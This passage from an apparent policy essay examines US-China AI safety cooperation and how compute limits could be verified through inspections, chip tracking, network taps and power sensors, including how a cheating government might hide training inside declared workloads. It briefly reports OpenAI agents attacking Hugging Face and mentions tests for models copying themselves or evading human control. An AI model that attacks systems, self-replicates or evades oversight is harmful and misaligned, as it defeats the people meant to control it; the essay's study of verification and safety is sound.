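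The China AI Safety and Development Association's role is less clear. It began on the sidelines of the Paris summit, and AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* counts it among the world's AI safety institutes. It can bring together leading Chinese experts and speak to foreigners on their behalf, but it appears to have no power to make a company hand over a model or delay a release. The Carnegie Endowment thinks the government supports it mainly because Beijing wants a part in global discussions. The association could therefore be willing to cooperate with other countries but have little influence within China, where economic growth comes first.

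There is no public record of the two bodies testing a model together. China's role in joint testing was already uncertain before the association began, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?*. China also remains outside the international network through which the American body has tested models with its allies.

### What keeps them apart

The most basic problem is that the Chinese association is not a true counterpart to an American government agency. CAICT, which runs its own safety tests, might be a closer match on technical work, and the Cyberspace Administration has the regulatory power. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that scattered responsibilities help explain why political will often fails to produce working cooperation, and that without agencies that can test models, set thresholds and authorize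 the next step, leaders' support "produces a channel rather than a process". Turnover in Washington makes this worse because a new administration replaces many of the senior people who know the subject.

Security rules are a more immediate obstacle. American testers can't discuss classified results with Chinese colleagues. Under US export law, showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen can count as an export, even inside the United States. In July 2026 Washington was still limiting Anthropic's Mythos 5 to approved American users, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. Chinese testers therefore could not have repeated an American test on the model that worried them most.

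Travel is difficult too. A 2020 presidential proclamation barred many Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to military-related institutions from entering the United States. In 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid traveling there. Researchers can hold short conferences elsewhere, such as in Singapore or Venice, but a year of work in a shared laboratory is much harder to relocate.

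Researchers can get around several of these obstacles by using open-weight models. The American body already tests Z.ai's models, which Chinese researchers can also download. Both sides could run the same published test for self-copying on the same model and compare scores in Singapore. If the scores differed, they would learn that their methods were inconsistent before they had to argue about a model that had actually escaped.

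## What binding limits would require

A binding limit would require each country to give up something it wants, such as a more capable model, and each would need some assurance that its rival was doing the same. By contrast, scientists in both countries can run the same published test without either government giving up anything important.

Cooperation on AI can reach four levels:

- Exchange of information: the governments tell each other about dangers, incidents and test methods. The AI dialogue and the incident channel belong here.
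- Matching voluntary rules: each country adopts a similar precaution for its own reasons and can drop it at any time.
- Shared red lines: both governments promise never to do, or never to allow, a specific thing. The Lima sentence on nuclear weapons is the only example so far.
- Checked limits: both governments cap the training or use of powerful models, and each can check that the other is complying.

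A red line can hold without checks if nobody much wants to cross it. A cap on training would stop both countries from doing something they currently spend enormous sums on, so it would need checks. It would also need four conditions to hold:

1. Both governments prefer mutual restraint to a race.
2. Each can detect cheating early enough to respond.
3. Each can respond in a way that leaves the cheat worse off.
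4. Each can bind its own companies and its own future leaders.

### Whether both sides want restraint

AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma over slowing down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The US and Chinese governments may face one too. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026) concludes that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained.

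Checks can supply that confidence, but they are useless if a government would rather race no matter what its rival does. In public, both governments sound as if they would. Trump rejects curbs on AI, and Beijing dismissed a coordinated slowdown as fearmongering.

The evidence for a different preference comes mostly from outside government. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said on a podcast, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development." Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) report in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for slower development. In an AP-NORC poll quoted by the blogger josefely (2026) in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS described leaders of frontier laboratories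 in both countries as converging on the importance of safety, though they could consider safety important without wanting to slow down.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a shock on the scale of the Cuban missile crisis could lead rivals to cooperate fairly quickly. Verification methods take much longer to develop, which is a good reason to prepare them before anyone has decided to use them. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants the American government to start this work through the AI dialogue.

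### When keeping the agreement pays

A government has a reason to comply when the gain from cheating is smaller than the chance of detection times the loss that follows:

G < p × L

Here G is what the government gains by cheating, p is the chance that the other side finds out in time, and L is what the government then loses, for instance through sanctions or a renewed race.

Suppose a secret training project is worth 10 units to a government, and it would lose 40 if the project were discovered. The government is better off complying if the chance of detection is above 10/40, or 25%. If inspectors and spies have a 5% chance of finding the project in any month, and the project takes 12 months, the total chance of detection is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. The expected loss is about 18 units, which is more than the 10 units the project is worth, so the government complies.

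If AI progress shortens the same project to four months and the inspectors are as good as before, the chance of detection falls to 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. The expected loss falls to about 7 units, less than the prize of 10, so cheating becomes worthwhile. To deter it, the inspectors would need a monthly detection chance of about 7%. If faster progress also doubled the prize to 20 units, they would need about 16%, more than three times the original 5%.

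These numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out a lot. The loss may shrink as the project advances, because a government that finishes a powerful enough model before anyone notices could ignore sanctions or defeat an attack. The gain can also be negative, since a leader who believed that a secret project would probably kill everyone, including its owners, would comply without any inspectors. Checks matter most for leaders who think the danger is real but expect their own side to manage it.

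### How one country would check the other

Baker and colleagues divide the work into two tasks. The checking country must confirm that the declared uses of large-scale computing follow the rules, and that there are no undeclared ones. By "large-scale" they mean thousands of AI chips running for several months. In practice the work could go as follows:

1. Each government declares its large data centers. The other compares the list with satellite images and its own intelligence.
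2. Inspectors count the chips at each site and compare the totals with manufacturers' sales records.
3. Meters record how much power the chips use. If a site uses far more than its declared work needs, somebody has to explain the difference.
4. Inspectors visit, sometimes at short notice, to look for extra chips, hidden cables or tampering.
5. Devices in the data center collect evidence of what the chips are computing, so that the checking country can test whether the owner's account is true.

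The last step is the hardest, because the evidence includes a company's most valuable secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) suggests a way to protect them. Suppose a Chinese company declares that it is using 10,000 chips only to answer customers' questions with an existing model. Equipment on the network turns all the data passing between the chips into cryptographic commitments, short strings that don't reveal the data but can later show whether it was changed. The checking country then picks some moments at random, and the company sends the real data for those moments to a neutral data center that both countries have built and guard together.

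Computers there confirm that the data matches the commitments, then test whether the work was what the company declared. They release only the result. If the chips had secretly been training a new model, the company would have to supply either false data, which wouldn't match the commitments, or real data, which would reveal the training.

A cheat could try to route traffic around the network equipment, so inspectors would also look at the cables and power meters. An AI model can give slightly different results when it runs the same calculation twice, so a check that reruns the work has to tolerate small differences. A clever cheat might hide something in those differences.

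People can also provide evidence. Baker and colleagues recommend whistleblower programs, staff interviews and ordinary spying alongside three technical methods: features inside the chips, network taps, and sensors that measure things like power. The six methods should work largely independently, so a cheater would have to defeat all of them.

### What exists and what is still a prototype

| Method | State in late 2026 | Main weakness |
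|---|---|---|
| Satellites and spying | In use | Can miss small sites and rarely reveals what chips compute |
| Inspections | Usable now | Take many people and leave gaps between visits |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Usable with little preparation | Depend on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Checks on where exported chips are | Feasible within about a year | Don't cover chips that China makes itself |
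| Network taps and rerunning work | Prototypes | Need equipment that both sides trust |
| Power and current sensors | Prototypes | A cheat may disguise one kind of work as another |
| New security features inside chips | Several years away | Neither side can fully inspect the other's chips |

The one-year estimate for location checks comes from Avellar and Grunewald's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). They designed the checks for export controls but say the checks could also help monitor a future agreement. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections as ready to use, but cites an assessment that the most demanding kind of audit, which includes destroying sample chips to examine them and continuous monitoring for deception, is not yet feasible.

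Engineers are now building some of the missing equipment. Amodo, a hardware firm, is connecting network taps to a rack of Nvidia H200 chips so it can rerun their computations, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Another company, Lucid Computing, has fitted racks of H100 servers with verification equipment for a government-funded team to attack. The team controls the test plan and publishes its findings, including failures. Lucid's project is probably the more useful one at this stage, because a method that only its inventors have tested won't convince a rival.

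*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the electric current supplied to an H200 to check declared workloads, including periods when training was hidden inside work declared as serving customers. An agreement would need the method to work across tens of thousands of chips, against a government trying to fool it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses how to record everything going in and out of a cluster when neither side trusts the other's processors. Somebody would still have to work out from that record whether the computing was legal.

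Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that countries could not yet verify rules on data center computing, but could after five years of serious effort. They thought that devices outside the chips might take only several months of focused work to design, build and deploy. But they expected verification of AI in weapons to remain limited even after five years. Baker and colleagues are a little more cautious, warning that it will probably be possible to evade the technical methods until researchers solve a long list of problems. Miles Brundage worked on both reports, so their broad agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be.

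In a July letter quoted by Fortune (2026), employees of AI companies wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to deliberately set the pace of frontier AI development. That is still true in December, although a willing government could start with inspections and interviews immediately.

### Smaller training runs

These requirements are easiest to meet when dangerous models need huge data centers. The computing needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year, according to an estimate used in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft agreement from MIRI by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025).

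Researchers measure training in FLOP, the number of basic calculations involved. Running at half their top speed in 16-bit arithmetic, 2,000 H100 chips could train a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days. With 16 chips, the same training would take about four years, too long to make hiding them worthwhile. But if the computing needed for a given capability kept falling by a factor of three each year, after four years an equally capable model would need only 1/81 as much, and the 16 chips could train it in 18 days. Inspectors would then have to find clusters small enough to fit in a closet, which they could previously ignore.

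Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the necessary computing by a factor of about seven. Another discovery like that could suddenly make an agreement's limits obsolete, possibly without the inspectors knowing.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers what monitoring under an agreement could miss. The countries checking compliance would very likely know about the large clusters, but a violator might keep small secret data centers and improve its algorithms there. Monitoring would still prevent it from using those algorithms in the biggest data centers. This protection is useful, but less so every year that algorithms improve. Harack and colleagues deliberately make worst-case assumptions, that algorithms improve rapidly and that developers can spread one training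 run across many small sites, and still think checks could work. Their plan therefore has to cover small data centers as well as large ones, which makes it far more intrusive.

### Answering a cheat

Detecting a violation helps only if the response comes in time. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a whole class of missiles, but it did not leave the treaty until 2019. That delay was tolerable because a few illegal missiles barely changed the balance between two large nuclear arsenals. AI is advancing so quickly that even a five-month delay might be too long.

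The quickest response to a violation is to resume training. This would deter a country from cheating only if the other country had kept its chips and staff ready, but keeping them ready also makes it easier to cheat. Scher and colleagues note that a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild if countries instead dismantled their AI chips and chip factories, but they favor keeping the chips so that people can go on using existing AI models safely.

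Ambiguous evidence is likely to be more common than clear proof of a violation. For example, a tap might fail for six hours, or an inspector might find 300 chips that the owner says it forgot to list. Negotiators would have to decide in advance how quickly the owner must explain, and what happens if the explanation is poor. Otherwise each side would be tempted to excuse its own companies and assume the worst of the other's.

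### Binding companies and successors

Washington has so far relied on promises from its companies. In September, six of them signed a voluntary accord with Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to go much further and pass a law that sets speed limits on AI that improves itself. The law would also place outside evaluators inside AI companies, with roughly the access of an employee. He calls these embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. Some government supervisors already work inside banks in a similar way. But the evaluators would reassure the American public more than Beijing, unless Chinese officials had some reason to trust them or could send their own.

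Beijing could impose a limit on its companies more easily than Washington could, but would find it harder to prove that it had. Chinese regulators could stop a training run with a phone call. But a government with that much power can also order a company to lie, and an engineer who reported a secret project to foreign inspectors would be taking a grave risk.

Neither country can easily bind its future leaders. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI within a day of taking office, and American presidents have withdrawn from arms treaties without a vote in Congress. A treaty approved by the Senate would be more binding than an unsigned understanding, but the current administration doesn't want one. Xi has no fixed term and no named successor, so a promise from him may last longer, though nobody knows what would happen to it after he leaves.

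### Three proposals

Scher and colleagues propose the most demanding agreement, which would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about 4 × 10²⁴, so the ban would cover training runs that were already ordinary at the time of the proposal. Nobody could keep chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. The United States and China would lead an executive council, and other countries would join through a mix of persuasion and pressure.

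The draft also prohibits research that would make general AI more capable. This provision is the most likely to repel scientists, and Scher and colleagues say they are not excited about it either. They include it because better algorithms make training cheaper. If algorithms kept improving, inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which they consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so interviews and whistleblowers could help enforce the ban.

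They expect the halt to last until researchers have built up a years-long record of solving alignment problems, which could take decades. They admit that the plan would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They also admit that the political will for it does not exist, and propose starting with small transparency measures. These losses are small to someone who accepts their estimate of the danger, but someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in 10,000 would be giving up decades of better medicine for a very small reduction in risk.

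*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) assumes the opposite, that governments will act on fear without any agreement. A rival that builds a vastly more powerful AI endangers everyone's survival if it loses control of the AI, and its enemies' survival if it keeps control. The paper argues that governments will therefore disable threatening projects before they succeed. It calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

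*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes the possible steps, from hacking and corrupting a model to destroying data centers or chip factories. It lists precedents such as the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear program and the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's. Neither country had nuclear weapons at the time, but China does, so an attack on a data center outside Beijing could lead to nuclear retaliation.

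The arrangement also depends on each side being able to see the other's projects and to sabotage them. *Against racing to AGI* favors deterrence over racing but warns that if developers became very good at resisting hackers and saboteurs, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. Better security at AI companies, which nearly everyone wants in order to stop theft, would thus make this kind of deterrence more violent. Deterrence by sabotage would also undermine the incident channel, because a government that regularly sabotages its rival's laboratories can't expect to be believed when it says an intrusion was an accident.

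The Carnegie Endowment's proposal, "AI safety in parallel", is far more modest and resembles MacCarthy and Schonander's narrow agenda. American and Chinese experts would share limited information about emerging threats and how to detect and reduce dangerous AI abilities, such as designing new pathogens or evading human control. Officials would use the government dialogue for more sensitive subjects and private talks for the rest.

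| | MIRI draft | Threat of sabotage | Safety in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of cooperation | Checked limits | None needed | Exchange of information |
| What each country gives up | Large training runs and some research | Any project its rival finds too threatening | Almost nothing |
| How each learns about the other | Inspections, chip tracking and spying | Mostly spying | What the other chooses to share |
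| Response to a violation | Sanctions, then disruption if necessary | Sabotage, and possibly military attack | None |
| What would defeat it | Small secret projects, or too little political will | Projects that resist sabotage | A race that neither side wants to leave |

The MIRI draft has more in common with MAIM's threat of sabotage than the table suggests, because Scher and colleagues also allow countries to disrupt a violator's project if sanctions fail. But their draft would first define a violation, while under MAIM each government decides for itself what is threatening. A cautious American company with a large new data center could look to Beijing exactly like a reckless one.

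The parallel approach is the only one the two governments could adopt this month. It would greatly help careless developers who want to be safer, but it would do very little about a race. That makes it a reasonable first step, though an inadequate one on its own if the danger is as great as Scher and colleagues believe.

### The case against, in Washington and Beijing

American skeptics of binding limits can quote the AI company Anthropic, which wrote in a June 2026 report that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that whoever continues while others pause could take the lead. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Gordon Goldstein points out that the report never mentions China, which he considers the greatest obstacle. He thinks Beijing's interest in safeguards is largely an attempt to weaken the American advantage.

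Skeptics can also point to earlier US–China agreements. In 2015 Xi and President Barack Obama promised that neither government would support hacking to steal business secrets, but three years later a senior NSA official said China was breaking that promise. According to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*, the 2020 Phase One trade deal did not rebalance trade but did improve some Chinese policies.

One reply is that the hacking pledge had no inspectors. Security companies did record fewer Chinese intrusions around that time, though the hackers may have become harder to spot. The episode is a good reason not to trust a promise without checks, but that supports adding checks more than it supports rejecting an agreement. China, however, has no experience with intrusive two-sided inspections like those Washington and Moscow accepted. It does admit inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention,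 so it doesn't reject inspections altogether.

A Chinese skeptic has equally good reasons to distrust the United States. China helped negotiate the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Trump left it in 2018 even though international inspectors had repeatedly found Iran in compliance, and the deal collapsed despite working verification. The United States also tightened its chip rules again days before the Shenzhen meeting. A Chinese official could ask what China would gain by opening its data centers to a country that might leave the agreement after its next election and keep everything its inspectors had learned.

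China's deeper fear is of being held behind permanently. A ban on large new training runs would let American companies keep their stronger models while preventing Chinese companies from training models to match them. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* recounts how a counterpart in Beijing responded to the writer's mention of American–Soviet nuclear coordination: "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." American statements feed this fear. Anthropic, which wants coordination with China, has also urged democracies not "to make it easier for the CCP to catch up".

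Simon Goldstein and Salib accept that China will not agree to permanent second place, and want Washington to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. Pressure might work, but it could also confirm Beijing's suspicions. Washington would probably also have to offer something, such as access to the best permitted models or a cap that let China catch up to a common level. Many members of Congress would hate either offer. This may be the hardest part of the negotiation, because better sensors can't solve it.

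Some Chinese experts are at least willing to discuss the details. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), published on November 24 by Chinese and Western researchers, looks at how to turn broad goals into specific claims that someone could check. It adds that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research and testing, as well as the involvement of public authorities.

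### What carries over from the Cold War

Enemies can verify each other's compliance with arms limits, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under the INF Treaty. American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in the Russian town of Votkinsk and examined anything leaving it that was large enough to hold a banned missile. Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Inspectors could watch the gates of a chip factory in much the same way, and few factories can make the most advanced chips.

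The comparison with missile limits fails in other ways too. A Soviet inspector could look at a missile but not take it, whereas someone who gets into a data center might copy the model. Missiles had one purpose and belonged to governments, but the same chips can be used to train a model that designs weapons or to translate a novel, and private companies own most of them. When Washington and Moscow first limited their long-range missiles in 1972, the Soviet Union had roughly caught up, so a freeze didn't leave it behind. China has not caught up in AI and may prefer to wait until it has before accepting limits.

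The biggest difference from earlier arms control is time. Anthropic observed in its report that regimes like the INF Treaty took decades to build and that "We don't have that long." AI negotiators could save some of that time by copying old methods, but the United States and China would still have to learn whether those methods work on each other.

The closest precedent for verifying a cap on AI training may be the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Like a cap on training, the treaty set a limit that each side had to check from outside, and Americans argued for years about whether they could measure Soviet tests accurately enough. In 1988 scientists from each country took their instruments to the other's test site and measured an explosion there, and the treaty took effect in 1990. American and Chinese engineers could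 try something similar at far lower cost by hiding a small training run in a rack of ordinary chips and letting the other country's engineers look for it.
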